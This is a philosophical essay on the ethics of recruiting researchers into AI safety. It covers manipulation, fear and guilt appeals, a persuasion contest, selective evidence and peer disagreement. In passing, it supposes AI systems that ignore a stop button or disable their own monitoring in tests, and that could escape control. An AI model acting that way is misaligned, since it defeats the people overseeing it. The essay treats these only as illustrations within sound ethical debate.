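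Philosophers have also long treated manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince the other person in good faith, and instead tries to get agreement by "bringing pressure to bear, in a deliberate and calculated way", on whatever in the person's motives looks exploitable. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms. Most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so they can accept another account for the rest.

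Applied to the messages, the accounts come out roughly like this:

| Message to Ines | Hidden influence? | Faulty beliefs or emotions? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes, one in ten | No, though the sender's hope goes unstated | No | No |
| "It would be wrong to stay in grasping" | No | Only if the sender doubts it, or if it's false, depending on the version | A little |
| The niece | No | Yes, at least the guilt | Yes |
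| An answer by tomorrow night | Only if the sender made up the deadline | Only if the sender made up the deadline | Yes, if the fellowship could wait |
| Everyone has signed | No | Probably not | Yes |

The view that manipulation is hidden influence may be the best account of what an app does to its users, but it implies that almost none of the appeals considered here are manipulative. Ines knows what the sender of the letter about the niece wants and can see how the sender is trying to get it, as the targets of guilt trips usually do. Gregory Whitfield's variant, on which a manipulator uses methods that keep their intentions deniable, fits a little better, since the letter never tells Ines what to do. But adding "so please apply" would make the sender's intention explicit, and it's hard to believe that this would make the letter acceptable.

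The message about the reading group is a difficult case for Noggle's original account. If everyone really has signed and Thursday really will be uncomfortable, then Ines's belief is true and her dread is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle answered that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. If Ines thinks she should read more before signing, but signs anyway to get it over with, the sender has induced a mistake. But she might calmly decide that signing is worth it for a pleasant Thursday. She would then have made no mistake about her own interests, yet everyone who later reads the list would take her name as evidence of what roboticists think about AI.

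The message about duty claims that Ines would do wrong by staying in grasping, which is doubtful given the objection from vocation. If the sender believes the claim, then the message is an honest error on Noggle's 1996 account, but it looks like manipulation on Hanna's. Hanna's verdict seems harsh, since anybody who sincerely gave bad moral advice would be a manipulator. Noggle's seems lenient towards fanatics, who could terrify people without manipulating them as long as they were frightened themselves. Michael Klenk's account falls between the two. He thinks manipulators are negligent, because they use a method without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. On his account, a recruiter who has thought about the objection from vocation and rejected it isn't negligent, but one who writes "wrong" because it gets more replies than "useful" is.

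That recruiter might also be the most common kind, because hardly anyone sets out to deceive a doctoral student for the sake of humanity. It's much easier to imagine a recruiter who believes every word, has noticed which paragraphs get replies, and has gradually stopped asking why. Marcia Baron's view covers this case too, because she thinks a person can manipulate through recklessness and without being aware of it.

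Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen thinks it is a cluster of features, such as exploiting a vulnerability or "getting into the target's head", with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. Her approach is more useful to a recruiter drafting a letter, who can decide whether to cut an appeal to fear or guilt without first settling whether to call it manipulation.

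### Fear that fits the danger

Using emotion doesn't by itself make an appeal manipulative. If it did, photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets would be manipulative, and so would asking a bully how he'd like to be treated the same way. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby has argued that graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. Smokers often know the statistics, and the photographs help them grasp what they already know.

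Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and guilt is fitting when you have done or are doing something wrong. These emotions can also be too strong or too weak, so a person can be too frightened of spiders and not frightened enough of driving tired. A calm scientist therefore isn't necessarily more rational than a frightened one. If Ines would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in a survey and then go back to her grippers without any unease, her feelings don't match her own estimate. A vivid picture of the catastrophe might bring them closer to it.

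Rabi appealed to fear when he compared Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction to a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia. The comparison added no new information about neutrons, but it made the number frightening. It's hard to see anything wrong with this, because Rabi used Fermi's own estimate and stated it openly, and Fermi could have replied that pneumonia was a bad comparison.

Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and thinks there's an opposite vice of withholding helpful advice, or of letting a guest drive home drunk because it would be awkward to say something. A recruiter who strips all feeling from the letter to Ines for fear of manipulating her may have that vice. People can also manipulate others into calm. If Ines's supervisor wants to keep her, knows that serious researchers are worried, and laughs the subject off as science fiction, he's trying to make her less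 afraid than she has reason to be. On Noggle's account, he's doing the same kind of thing as the person who wrote the letter about the niece.

Even if appeals to fear are allowed, part of the problem with that letter is that a picture can't show a probability. The sender does write "if we're right", but the image of a four-year-old can easily distract Ines from those words. If the chance of disaster is one in ten, the niece grows up and finishes school nine times out of ten, and nothing in the letter helps Ines keep both outcomes in mind. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A recruiter who wants Ines's fear to match the probability can tell her both the chance of disaster and the chance of avoiding it.

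A recruiter can't write a neutral letter, because every letter has to put something first, but that doesn't excuse much. In the encyclopedia's example, a man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into people. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, so that the rival is late for the interview.

The guilt in the letter is harder to defend than the fear. The sender writes that Ines will have been "teaching a gripper to pick up mugs during the years when we could still have stopped it", which invites her to feel responsible for the death of a child. If her staying put has a one in 20 million chance of making the difference, as in the earlier example, some unease may fit, or a sense that she has put off thinking about something important, but guilt for a child's death doesn't. Guilt would fit if Ines were hiding test results that showed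 a robot ignoring its stop button, and a colleague could then make her feel dreadful about it without manipulating her.

Guilt does more damage when somebody uses it to stop questions. Suppose Ines writes back to ask where the one in ten comes from, and the recruiter answers, "How can you quibble about numbers when we're talking about her life?" The reply treats her question as a sign of bad character. Ines now has to choose between checking the argument and feeling like a decent person, and the more doubtful the argument is, the more she needs to check it. The reply is manipulation on both the trickery account and the pressure account, because it makes her feel guilty about a reasonable question and pressures her not to ask it. A good test of an emotional letter is therefore how the sender responds to the first sceptical answer.

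Selective evidence is the hardest fault to see, because every sentence can be true. The recruiter sends Ines the warnings of Hinton and Bengio but leaves out LeCun, or sends the argument without the best reply to it. A recruiter who leaves extinction out of a pitch because it sounds odd is selecting too. Nobody can include everything, and we don't usually say that a barrister manipulates the jury by leaving out the other side's case, because the jury knows the barrister's role and will hear from the other side. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it's wrong, breaks the terms of the relationship between two people, and that those terms vary. Scientists mostly expect a colleague who passes on evidence to mention what counts against it. So Ines could fairly complain if someone in her reading group sent her one-sided evidence, but she'd have less to complain about if it came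 from a campaign that stated its aim openly.

### Prizes for arguments that work

In the spring of 2022, a group at the Center for AI Safety ran the AI Safety Arguments Competition, which offered $20,000, split among roughly 20 to 40 winners, for paragraphs and for one-liners of 25 words or fewer on why AI safety matters. The organisers wanted to reach policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. They described the researchers as people who might have heard talk of extinction before and "were not compelled to act". They planned to test the arguments on each audience afterwards and use the best in outreach. They would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness. Arguments could not be misleading, and factual claims needed a source.

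A reader named John objected on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, that the contest paid for arguments optimised to convince people rather than for true ones. He also complained that it offered no money for arguments that the risk is no big deal, and that it asked for one-liners. John didn't want the organisers to cancel it. He thought it might well be worth doing, but that people who do something of this kind should have to put up with complaints, so that nobody does it lightly.

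His fellow readers defended the contest in several ways, and some of the defences were better than others:

- **The emergency.** If the world really is ending, one reader argued, and political persuasion is needed to save it, then it's rational to use whatever persuades, since careful argument had failed so far. The reader took it for granted that rhetoric had the better record.
- **Everyone does it.** Most movements employ people to write slogans, and they do so once they've decided what they believe. Another reader answered that this proves too much, because movements also expel dissidents.
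- **Spreading the truth.** The aim, on this view, was to communicate a conclusion well, and debating it was a task for another day.
- **The rules.** An organiser replied to John that they were looking for the subset of sound arguments that are also effective.

The strongest defense is that these messages spread the truth. We don't expect a health ministry to fund the best case against vaccines whenever it prints a leaflet. But estimates of the danger from AI vary so widely that "the truth" here can only be a modest claim, such as that nobody has good grounds for being sure the risk is tiny. A one-liner is poorly suited to conveying that. The publicly posted entries included a question about whether the reader wanted to go down in history as the person who gambled humanity away, and the figure "10-20% (?)" for experts' average estimate of the chance of extinction, with the question mark in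 the original.

The organiser's reply about soundness is right and answers the worst of the charge, but it doesn't answer the complaint about one-sidedness, because a collection can mislead even if each item in it is sound. One entrant pointed out that in 1903 the *New York Times* said heavier-than-air flight was one to ten million years away, less than ten weeks before it happened. Another quoted Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic energy as "moonshine". But a contest like this will collect the occasions when doubters were wrong and leave out the much duller ones when they were right, so someone who reads twenty such entries learns nothing about how often doubters are wrong.

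The same goes for the number of arguments. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and hears that somebody has gathered 80 strong arguments for taking it seriously. A prize fund would turn up that many perhaps 95 times in 100 if the danger is real, and perhaps 90 times in 100 if it isn't, because clever people would still want the money. By Bayes' rule, the news should raise her estimate from 10% to about 10.5%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result, because the organisers would probably have collected many strong arguments either way. Ines can still judge each argument on its merits, but she can't treat the number and polish of the arguments as evidence, as a person who doesn't know about the prize is likely to do.

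One participant supplied a good illustration from an activist group's documentary from the "satanic panic", the 1980s scare about secret crimes by devil-worshippers. An expert in the film told viewers that they might not believe in the occult, but that some people do and will do bad things because of it. The participant rightly admired how simple and effective the line was, but people used it to spread a baseless panic. Another participant got GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write nine usable warnings about AI in one go.

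Not all the emotional entries were bad. One began by conceding that opinions vary and that many who worry think disaster is unlikely. It then gave crowd forecasts for this century of about 5% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 2.5% for extinction, and asked how willing you'd be to take a pill from a pile of 100 if five were poison. This is close to what Rabi did. It's frightening, but the number is in plain view and anybody can check the comparison. It is slightly off, because a poison pill kills whoever takes it, while most people might survive a catastrophe. To match the risk of extinction, the pile should hold two or three poison pills. This is a mistake rather than a trick, and the entry gives readers the figures they need to find it.

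### What the critics wanted instead

One reader suggested giving half the money to the best arguments against AI safety. Another thought prizes for both sides might persuade sceptics better, since the organisers could say they had paid for the strongest opposing case and then present it. Someone objected that it would be foolish to build rhetorical weapons for the other side, and that the two halves might cancel out. The reply was that they would cancel out only if truth made no difference to the quality of an argument, and that if the danger is real, the arguments for it should be better.

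An organiser replied that good thinking didn't require symmetry in a community whose opinions already leaned one way, and was more worried about misleading arguments going unchallenged. But that lean looks more like a reason to pay for arguments on the other side. Another reply was that the organisers might open the contest to arguments in either direction and would discuss it. Someone also proposed paying for refutations of the submitted arguments, which would have directly addressed the organiser's worry.

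John proposed a different remedy: reward fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion. Somebody asked how judges could grade that, since persuasion is easy to measure, for example by how far an argument moves people on a five-point scale. The suggested answer was to test whether people who had read an entry could pass for someone worried about AI safety, say in a multiple-choice quiz about what such a person would think. A writer can't score well on this test by frightening people, because readers pass only if they can explain the argument accurately, whether or not they accept it.

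The forum's moderators moved the post off the front page, where posts have to explain and not persuade. The announcement was more a request for persuasion than an attempt at it, but they decided that the principle applied. One moderator said he hadn't thought hard about this when he first put the post on the front page. After reading John's comment, he agreed with Raemon, another moderator, to move it to its authors' personal blog. Everyone could still read it and enter.

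The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, from August 2022, reports the outcome of a contest that drew more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers sorted the entries, the staff reviewed and fact-checked them, and the Center released roughly the top tenth, with prizes of different sizes. It also warned people to know their audience and asked them to get in touch before using the arguments in public. The announcement contains no results from tests on policymakers, executives or researchers, so as far as it shows, the judges were guessing what would work on those audiences.

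ThomasW, one of the organisers, explained some of the judging in the forum's comments. The judges ignored entrants' names and other readers' votes, but gave some weight to quotations from famous people, reasoning that Stephen Hawking impresses the outside world and a popular forum user doesn't. They are surely right about audiences. But Hawking was a cosmologist, and if policymakers trust him on AI more than his knowledge of it deserves, an advocate who relies on his name is relying on their mistake. The judges also declined to rank the best 80 or so entries because, ThomasW said, there probably isn't an objective order and it depends on the audience.

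In the same August announcement, the Center for AI Safety offered another $20,000 for explainers of AI safety topics that people with no background could follow. It asked for pieces that drew on several sources, and gave examples of good work, noting that they didn't always agree with each other. The suggested topics still included summaries of the case for AI safety, so the center hadn't changed its approach entirely. But the offer was closer to what John had asked for, though there's no sign that his comment was the reason.

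### Whether the stakes excuse it

Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI agent, can get her to reveal its location by playing on her guilt. Few people would want him to hold back. This example from the encyclopedia is the main reason why hardly any philosopher thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. More commonly, they think it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. On another view, there's only a presumption against manipulation, which can disappear altogether, as it does when a footballer fools a goalkeeper. Baron combines the two views, holding that even when the presumption applies, manipulation can be justified if it prevents a great harm and there's no less wrongful way to prevent it.

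A recruiter could argue that AI is a bomb under every city at once. The recruiter might add that Ines would agree if she thought it through, so the letter about the niece only gets her sooner to a conclusion she would have reached herself. Manipulation does sometimes seem to support a person's own judgment, as when Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is about to go back to him, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Likewise, if Ines had already chosen to move into AI safety but kept putting off the application, a friend who nagged her shamelessly might be doing her a favour. But the recruiter is relying on a decision that Ines hasn't made, and it is much easier to predict that she would make it if you badly want her to.

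The comparison with the bomb also leaves out what the recruiter needs from Ines. Irving needs only an address, and it doesn't matter why Tonya gives it to him. The recruiter needs years of good judgment about which systems are dangerous, which results to distrust, and whether a project is helping. Claudia Mills writes that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". That is true of getting an address but not of recruiting a scientist. If Ines joins because she can't bear to think about her niece, she has no particular reason to prefer a useful project to a useless one, since either will relieve the feeling. Someone with a sadder story could also win her over, and that person may be recruiting for a company that builds the systems she fears.

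Massimo Renzo's account helps to explain why it isn't enough that Ines ends up in the right career. He thinks we can manipulate people into doing what they have good reason to do, if we get them to do it for the wrong reason. Noggle's newer view, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, is more favorable to the recruiter, since a mistake that leads to the right career may not seem very bad. But the mistake does matter to Ines's colleagues, who will ask what convinced her and find one more person who is worried for reasons she can't state.

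Manipulation also damages trust, and much of the harm falls on other people. If Ines realizes that the letter was manipulative, she'll trust the next one less, even if it's an honest one from somebody else with better evidence. Scientists who warn the public about AI depend on people assuming they'd say so if they thought the danger was small. Each advocate who says whatever works weakens that assumption a little. Trust will be worthless if everybody dies, as a recruiter may reply, but it's also one of the few means anyone has of getting governments and rival companies to act before that happens.

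Advocates who manipulate people also lose the objections that an honest letter brings back, and they may not notice the loss until late. Ines can reply to an honest letter by asking how anyone arrived at the millionth, and the recruiter, in trying to answer, perhaps discovers that there isn't an answer. She can reply to the letter about the niece only with a yes or a no. Over the years, people who respond to guilt would join the field, people who ask awkward questions would drift away, and those who remained would find one another's agreement reassuring. If recruiters frightened enough researchers into saying 10% in surveys, other recruiters could then quote that figure as the independent judgment of the profession. Nobody could tell from the surveys alone that this had happened, so the movement's best evidence would be worthless.

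Even after weighing all this, a consequentialist may conclude, perhaps sometimes correctly, that a particular manipulative letter to someone who will never find out does more good than harm. But anyone who believes the stakes are large enough can use the same reasoning. Some people believe that AI will cure most diseases and that every year of delay causes millions of deaths. Others believe that if their own country slows down, a dictatorship will build the decisive system. If extreme stakes justify manipulation, all of them may write to Ines about her niece, who could die of a disease that AI would have cured or grow up under a tyranny. Ines would then end up working for whichever side had the best writers. Each side would claim to be an exception because it is right, but Ines, like anyone else, can only find out which side is right through open argument.

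The excuse is most plausible when the manipulation is small. Suppose an engineer is about to release a system tonight. His colleague has seen it disable its own monitoring in a test, but he is too tired and proud to look at the results. If she shames him into waiting until morning by bringing up his children, most of us would forgive her. She knows what the danger is and what the delay will achieve, he loses one evening, and the next day she can show him the test, tell him what she did and apologise. The recruiter who wins Ines over with the letter about her niece could also tell her and apologise on her first morning in the new job. If it's hard to imagine that conversation going well, that is a good reason not to send the letter.

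## What is owed to an expert who may disagree

Suppose Ines answers the letter about her duty with an objection from her own field. Robot hands still drop unfamiliar objects, she writes, so an AI system that killed everybody would have nobody left to repair its power stations, and a clever system would know that. The recruiter may have a good reply, perhaps that the system would wait until robots improved, or would keep some people alive to do the repairs, which would be dreadful but not extinction. Or the recruiter may have no reply, and may be tempted to tell her she'd see the answer if she read more.

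Epistemic respect means treating a person as a competent judge of reasons who may turn out to be right. A recruiter who picked Ines because she's clever can easily grant that she's competent. It's harder to grant that she may be right, because then the recruiter can't assume she objects only because she hasn't understood yet. So the recruiter has to give her reasons she can check, including the basis for the one-in-ten estimate and not only the names of people who believe it. The recruiter also has to tell her that informed people disagree, and answer her point about power stations on its merits. If she turns out to be right about the repairs, the recruiter should lower their own estimate a little, even if fewer people then apply.

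### True conclusions and missing evidence

A recruiter can fail at this without writing a false word. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is arguing with Bob for a strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob hesitate. She thinks he'd be mistaken to hesitate, so she keeps the facts to herself. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

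- Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
- She believes the claim and thinks the evidence justifies it.
- She knows something true that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead him.
- Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Suppose the recruiter tells Ines that the median AI researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. The recruiter also knows that a third of the same researchers would be most optimistic about a faster pace of development, but leaves this out because Ines would "take it the wrong way". This case meets all five conditions.

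Breakey argues that this does harm even if the claim is true. Bob agreed to have an argument, but Anna is doing something else, which works only as long as he doesn't find out. She has also made up his mind for him on a matter he's entitled to decide himself. Her success is fragile, since Bob may drop his new belief, and his trust in Anna, when he learns the missing facts. And because Anna never hears what Bob would have said about those facts, he can't correct her if she is the one who's mistaken.

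Breakey is fairly lenient about ordinary persuasion. Anna needn't search her memory for counter-evidence, and she may put her best points first. She needn't raise what Bob already knows, so the recruiter doesn't have to remind Ines that chatbots make silly mistakes. A short letter has no room for everything, but lack of space no longer excuses an omission by the second or third long conversation. Putting an awkward fact in the small print so that nobody notices it is still suppression. Declared advocates, like the barrister, may be one-sided. The hard cases arise when the two people understand the conversation differently. Breakey's example is a best friend who sells cars, and a member of Ines's reading group who also recruits for the fellowship is in much the same position. Ines may hear a friend thinking aloud while the friend assumes that everybody knows it's a pitch.

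He does allow that consequences might be decisive in especially rare, urgent and high-stakes circumstances. A recruiter will say that the present circumstances qualify. But Ines and the recruiter disagree about whether there is an emergency, so it would be circular to cite the emergency as a reason for hiding evidence on that question.

Good reasons can also be given too often or at the wrong moment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna 2025) discusses George Tsai's case of Peter, who bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, and Claire might be rational to accept them, but she still loses something because she now has to weigh them together with the fact that her father is pressing them on her. *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai 2014) argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic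 when it comes from distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on what is hers to decide. A career is a clear example of such a decision. If Ines's supervisor sent her an argument for AI safety every Monday, she could fairly ask him to stop even if she found no fault in the arguments.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic but holds that such paternalism is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This suggests first asking Ines whether she wants to hear the case. Staying silent isn't automatically respectful, though. Galley argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that we have at least some obligation not to let distrust of people make us give up on persuading them. A recruiter who never writes to senior roboticists, assuming they're too set in their ways, has decided that they can't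 respond to reasons.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose Ines does want to hear the case, reads everything, and puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, while the recruiter still says one in ten. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they're equally well placed to get a question right, but don't agree on what peers should do when they discover a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study of such disagreement as a "mere infant" compared with many of its other topics.

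Conciliationists think that when peers disagree, each should move towards the other's opinion. On the best-known version, they should give both opinions equal weight and split the difference. Opponents think that a person may sometimes stand firm. One old objection is that conciliationists ought to split the difference with the philosophers who reject conciliationism. Justin (2025) defends the view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, while acknowledging that someone has already declared it dead.

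Even splitting the difference between 10% and 0.1% isn't simple. The ordinary average is 5.05%, but someone who thinks in ratios would choose 1%, which is a tenth of 10% and ten times 0.1%. The recruiter will probably prefer the first and Ines the second, but both require the recruiter to lower the 10% estimate. Anyone who thinks the recruiter may keep it needs a reason to believe Ines has made a mistake, beyond the fact that her estimate is 0.1%.

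One possible reason is that they aren't peers. The recruiter may have thought about AI risk for years, and Ines for a weekend. But she knows far more about what machines can do in the physical world, so she may be better placed to judge some parts of the argument and worse placed to judge others. They can only find out which parts by comparing their reasons in detail. That takes longer than comparing numbers, and recruiters rarely set aside the time.

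A recruiter might also tell Ines that twenty thoughtful friends agree on 10%. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they talked each other into the number than if they reached it separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work with, live with and date one another, and where a small circle of donors pays for much of the work. The shared opinion in Ines's own laboratory may be no better as evidence, if everybody there laughs at the subject because the professor does.

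### When outreach studies only the framing

In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns gave eight introductions to AI safety to randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 people rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for their peers tended to get the highest ratings. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI got the lowest. Gates and Burns concluded that the field could use more short technical primers and more lists of problems that mainstream researchers could start on immediately.

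A reader complained that the study seemed to assume the arguments were correct and investigate only their framing. Many participants appeared to know the basic ideas already without accepting them. The reader wanted to know why knowledgeable people had other priorities, and found it suspicious that these people got so little intellectual credit.

The complaint is partly unfair to Gates, who had also interviewed about 100 researchers on the arguments for AI safety and pointed the reader to a talk on what they disagreed about. It is a fairer criticism of this study's design. If all the participants had found a fatal flaw in Carlsmith's argument, their ratings would have led to a recommendation to send people something other than Carlsmith. The flaw itself would have been somewhere in the written answers, which Gates and Burns did at least publish.

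Framing research to suit an audience isn't disrespectful in itself. Dan Kahan, who studies how values affect people's views of science, recommends presenting climate change to conservatives as a chance for businesses to innovate. McKenna thinks that someone persuaded this way can be perfectly rational, because the new frame removes something that kept them from appreciating the evidence. Describing AI safety in machine learning terms might do the same for Ines's colleagues. But this helps only if the evidence is sound, and the people choosing the frame are badly placed to notice if it isn't. Researchers could ask study participants for their strongest objection, then pay somebody to answer it or report that they couldn't. This would cost little more than the ratings did.

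Another answer in the same discussion was that the disagreement isn't suspicious, because AI researchers may have different goals. A selfish person might reasonably keep working on AI even if the risk is high. This could explain why people who accept the danger don't change jobs, but not why others reject the argument. It also gives recruiters a reason not to ask those people why they disagree.

Personal reasons surely play some part in an expert's disagreement. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, assumes that we hold our political beliefs largely for personal reasons that have little to do with evidence, and argues that a persuader who ignores those reasons is being insensitive. A scientist's belief that her life's work is harmless may be similar. It would be odd to discuss the danger with Ines as though her career weren't at stake. It would be worse to tell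 her that she holds her view because of her career, and the same could be said of the recruiter.

### How far expertise in machine learning goes

The complaint rests on the idea that the people who build AI systems know best how those systems will behave. There is much truth in this. A central claim in the argument that AI is dangerous is that training can leave a system with slightly wrong aims, and researchers who train systems every day can tell whether a proposed mechanism resembles anything they've seen. People outside the mainstream have also made mistakes that mainstream researchers might have caught. Transformer reports that LessWrong has historically endorsed unsubstantiated claims, for example that AIs will be "rational agents", and that language researchers are tired of watching newcomers rediscover their methods.

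But nobody has trained a system far more capable than people, so nobody knows from experience how one behaves. Ines has good judgment about grippers because when one fails, it drops the mug in front of her, but nobody will find out for twenty years whether a forecast about 2045 was right. The AI Impacts respondents put full automation decades later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, which suggests their forecasts don't rest on firm knowledge. Several steps of the argument are also outside machine learning, such as whether a company would switch off a profitable system on a suspicion, or how governments would react to a near miss.

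Academic opinion has also changed fast. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off the community worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told the same publication that safety is now a "super, super hot topic". So the earlier dismissal probably didn't rest on a careful refutation, and the new enthusiasm may not rest on a careful argument either.

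None of this makes the recruiter an expert. If machine learning researchers can't know what future systems will do, then people who have read a lot about AI risk can't either, and they have less experience with present ones. It is reasonable to divide the argument into parts and see who knows about each. The recruiter should probably defer to Ines on the repair of power stations, unless a better roboticist can be consulted. Neither of them has expertise on whether companies would take the risk. Nor can either settle the remaining questions by citing credentials, because LeCun and Bengio both have them and disagree.

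### Leaving out extinction

Another reader of Gates and Burns's study noticed that some of the better-liked introductions were less direct about extinction. The reader was open to the idea that gentler texts persuade more people, but worried that those people might end up on topics that do less to prevent it. The study can't say how much directness costs. Everybody had the same recommended reading order and could see the authors' names, and Carlsmith's talk was philosophical as well as direct. Still, some participants did object to a focus on existential risk, so a recruiter has some reason to leave it out. The recruiter might write to Ines like this:

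> We're trying to get robots to stop reliably when told to, even when stopping means failing at the task. It's a nasty control problem, and hardly anybody in grasping has looked at it. Would you like to see our data?

Or like this:

> We're trying to get robots to stop reliably when somebody tells them to, even when stopping means failing at the task. It's a nasty control problem, and you may like it for its own sake. I work on it because I think there's perhaps a one in ten chance that we lose control of much more capable systems and they kill everybody. Plenty of good people in the field think that's silly. I hope you'll join us either way.

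There's a decent case for the shorter letter. It gives Ines real reasons to do the work, since robots that stop when told are worth having even if no machine ever threatens anyone. People with different motives cooperate on the same project, and we don't expect a colleague to explain his views on humanity's future before asking for help with a sensor. The letter also puts no moral pressure on her. Marius Hobbhahn's advice to explain rather than convince may support the letter less than it seems to, because he proposes explaining why some people think AI safety matters.

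If the recruiter's group judges projects by how much they reduce the risk of extinction, that will later affect which problems it gives Ines, which results excite it and when it drops her favourite line of work. She'd want to know this before she gave up her research on grasping. In Transformer, Saphra compares academics' suspicion of the field to their suspicion of somebody recruiting for a religion, and Ines may feel something similar when she finds out. The letter also keeps the recruiter's most doubtful belief from someone well qualified to criticise it.

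The longer letter respects Ines more, mainly because she can act on what it tells her. She can take on the problem while rejecting the motive, or write back about power stations. The letter still opens with the technical problem, which is fair because putting that first doesn't hide the rest. Candour requires giving the extinction argument when Ines asks why the recruiter cares, and before she makes a decision that depends on the answer, but not in every paper on robot control.

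Some philosophers would let the recruiter say less. Stephen John argues that science communicators should report only claims that are well established by their field's standards, and that they may leave out uncertainties that would confuse people. McKenna suggests that John may be right about climate change, because the stakes there are existential. That argument doesn't extend to recruiting for AI safety, because John lets communicators simplify only established findings, and a 10% chance of extinction from AI is nowhere near established. If anything, his rule favours the shorter letter, since the unreliability of present systems is well established. But a scientist who says "this is my own judgment, and many colleagues reject it" isn't reporting a finding, so the rule doesn't stop the recruiter from mentioning extinction.

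McKenna also uses John's account of science denial against him. If deniers mostly suspect scientists of saying what serves their own interests, then scientists who leave out the awkward parts confirm that suspicion. Figdor (2023) argues that John's case against sincerity, transparency and honesty fails, at least for science journalists.

### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same conflict in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. As a scientist, he said, he was bound to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and caveats. As a human being, he wanted to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate, which required public support and therefore a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simple, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind"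 that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

For years, Schneider's opponents quoted his statement without its ending. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, who thought environmentalists were far too gloomy, used the American Physical Society's newsletter to attribute to him a remark about stretching the truth that he had never made. Simon withdrew it after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the newsletter that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means.

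The missing sentence does change the meaning, because without it the passage sounds like permission to trade honesty for effect. Even so, anyone who makes little mention of their doubts isn't telling the whole truth, and hoping that honesty and effectiveness will coincide doesn't explain how they can. But Schneider also recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at several lengths, from short articles to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to warn audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, while "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions.

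Rabi's remark about a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia is the kind of metaphor he meant, since it's alarming and also conveys the uncertainty. The ladder helps less if all the doubts are on the upper rungs. Ines may read only the letter, so it should include at least the main doubt, for the same reason that small print doesn't excuse Anna. His distinction between odds and choices would improve most recruiting letters. A writer who runs together a subjective probability ("one in ten") and a moral judgment ("you ought to switch") encourages Ines to think that "you should change jobs" is a scientific finding.

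The bind constrains a recruiter less than it did Schneider. He was talking about television and newspapers, where nobody had time for the caveats. A recruiter writing to one roboticist can write as much as she's willing to read, and can then answer her questions.

### Who may reproach her

Suppose an engineer at a company that builds the systems he warns about tells Ines it would be wrong to stay in grasping. She might answer, "You first." Philosophers discuss this reaction under the heading of standing, a person's entitlement to make a moral demand or to blame somebody for ignoring it. People can lose standing by breaking the rule they invoke or by contributing to the wrong they complain about. Sometimes they never had it, because the matter was none of their business. A man who left the gas on can hardly scold his neighbour for failing to smell it, but she should still leave the building.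 Likewise, even if the engineer lacks standing to blame Ines, his warning may be true and give her reason to act.

Standing has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but the engineer's interests do bear on how far Ines should trust what he tells her. If he sends an argument, she can check it herself, and his salary doesn't make it any better or worse. If he asks her to take his word about what he has seen at work, his salary matters a good deal, though it's hard to say in which direction it would bias him. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", which means warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the good people who must build the technology first. On that account, a frightening message is good for business. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.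 Ines therefore can't correct for his employer simply by halving or doubling his estimate.

Other people have interests too. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and many of the people it pays would need new jobs if the danger turned out not to be real. It is also Transformer's main funder. Ines's supervisor has an interest in keeping her. If having an interest disqualified a speaker, hardly anyone who knew the subject could talk to her about it.

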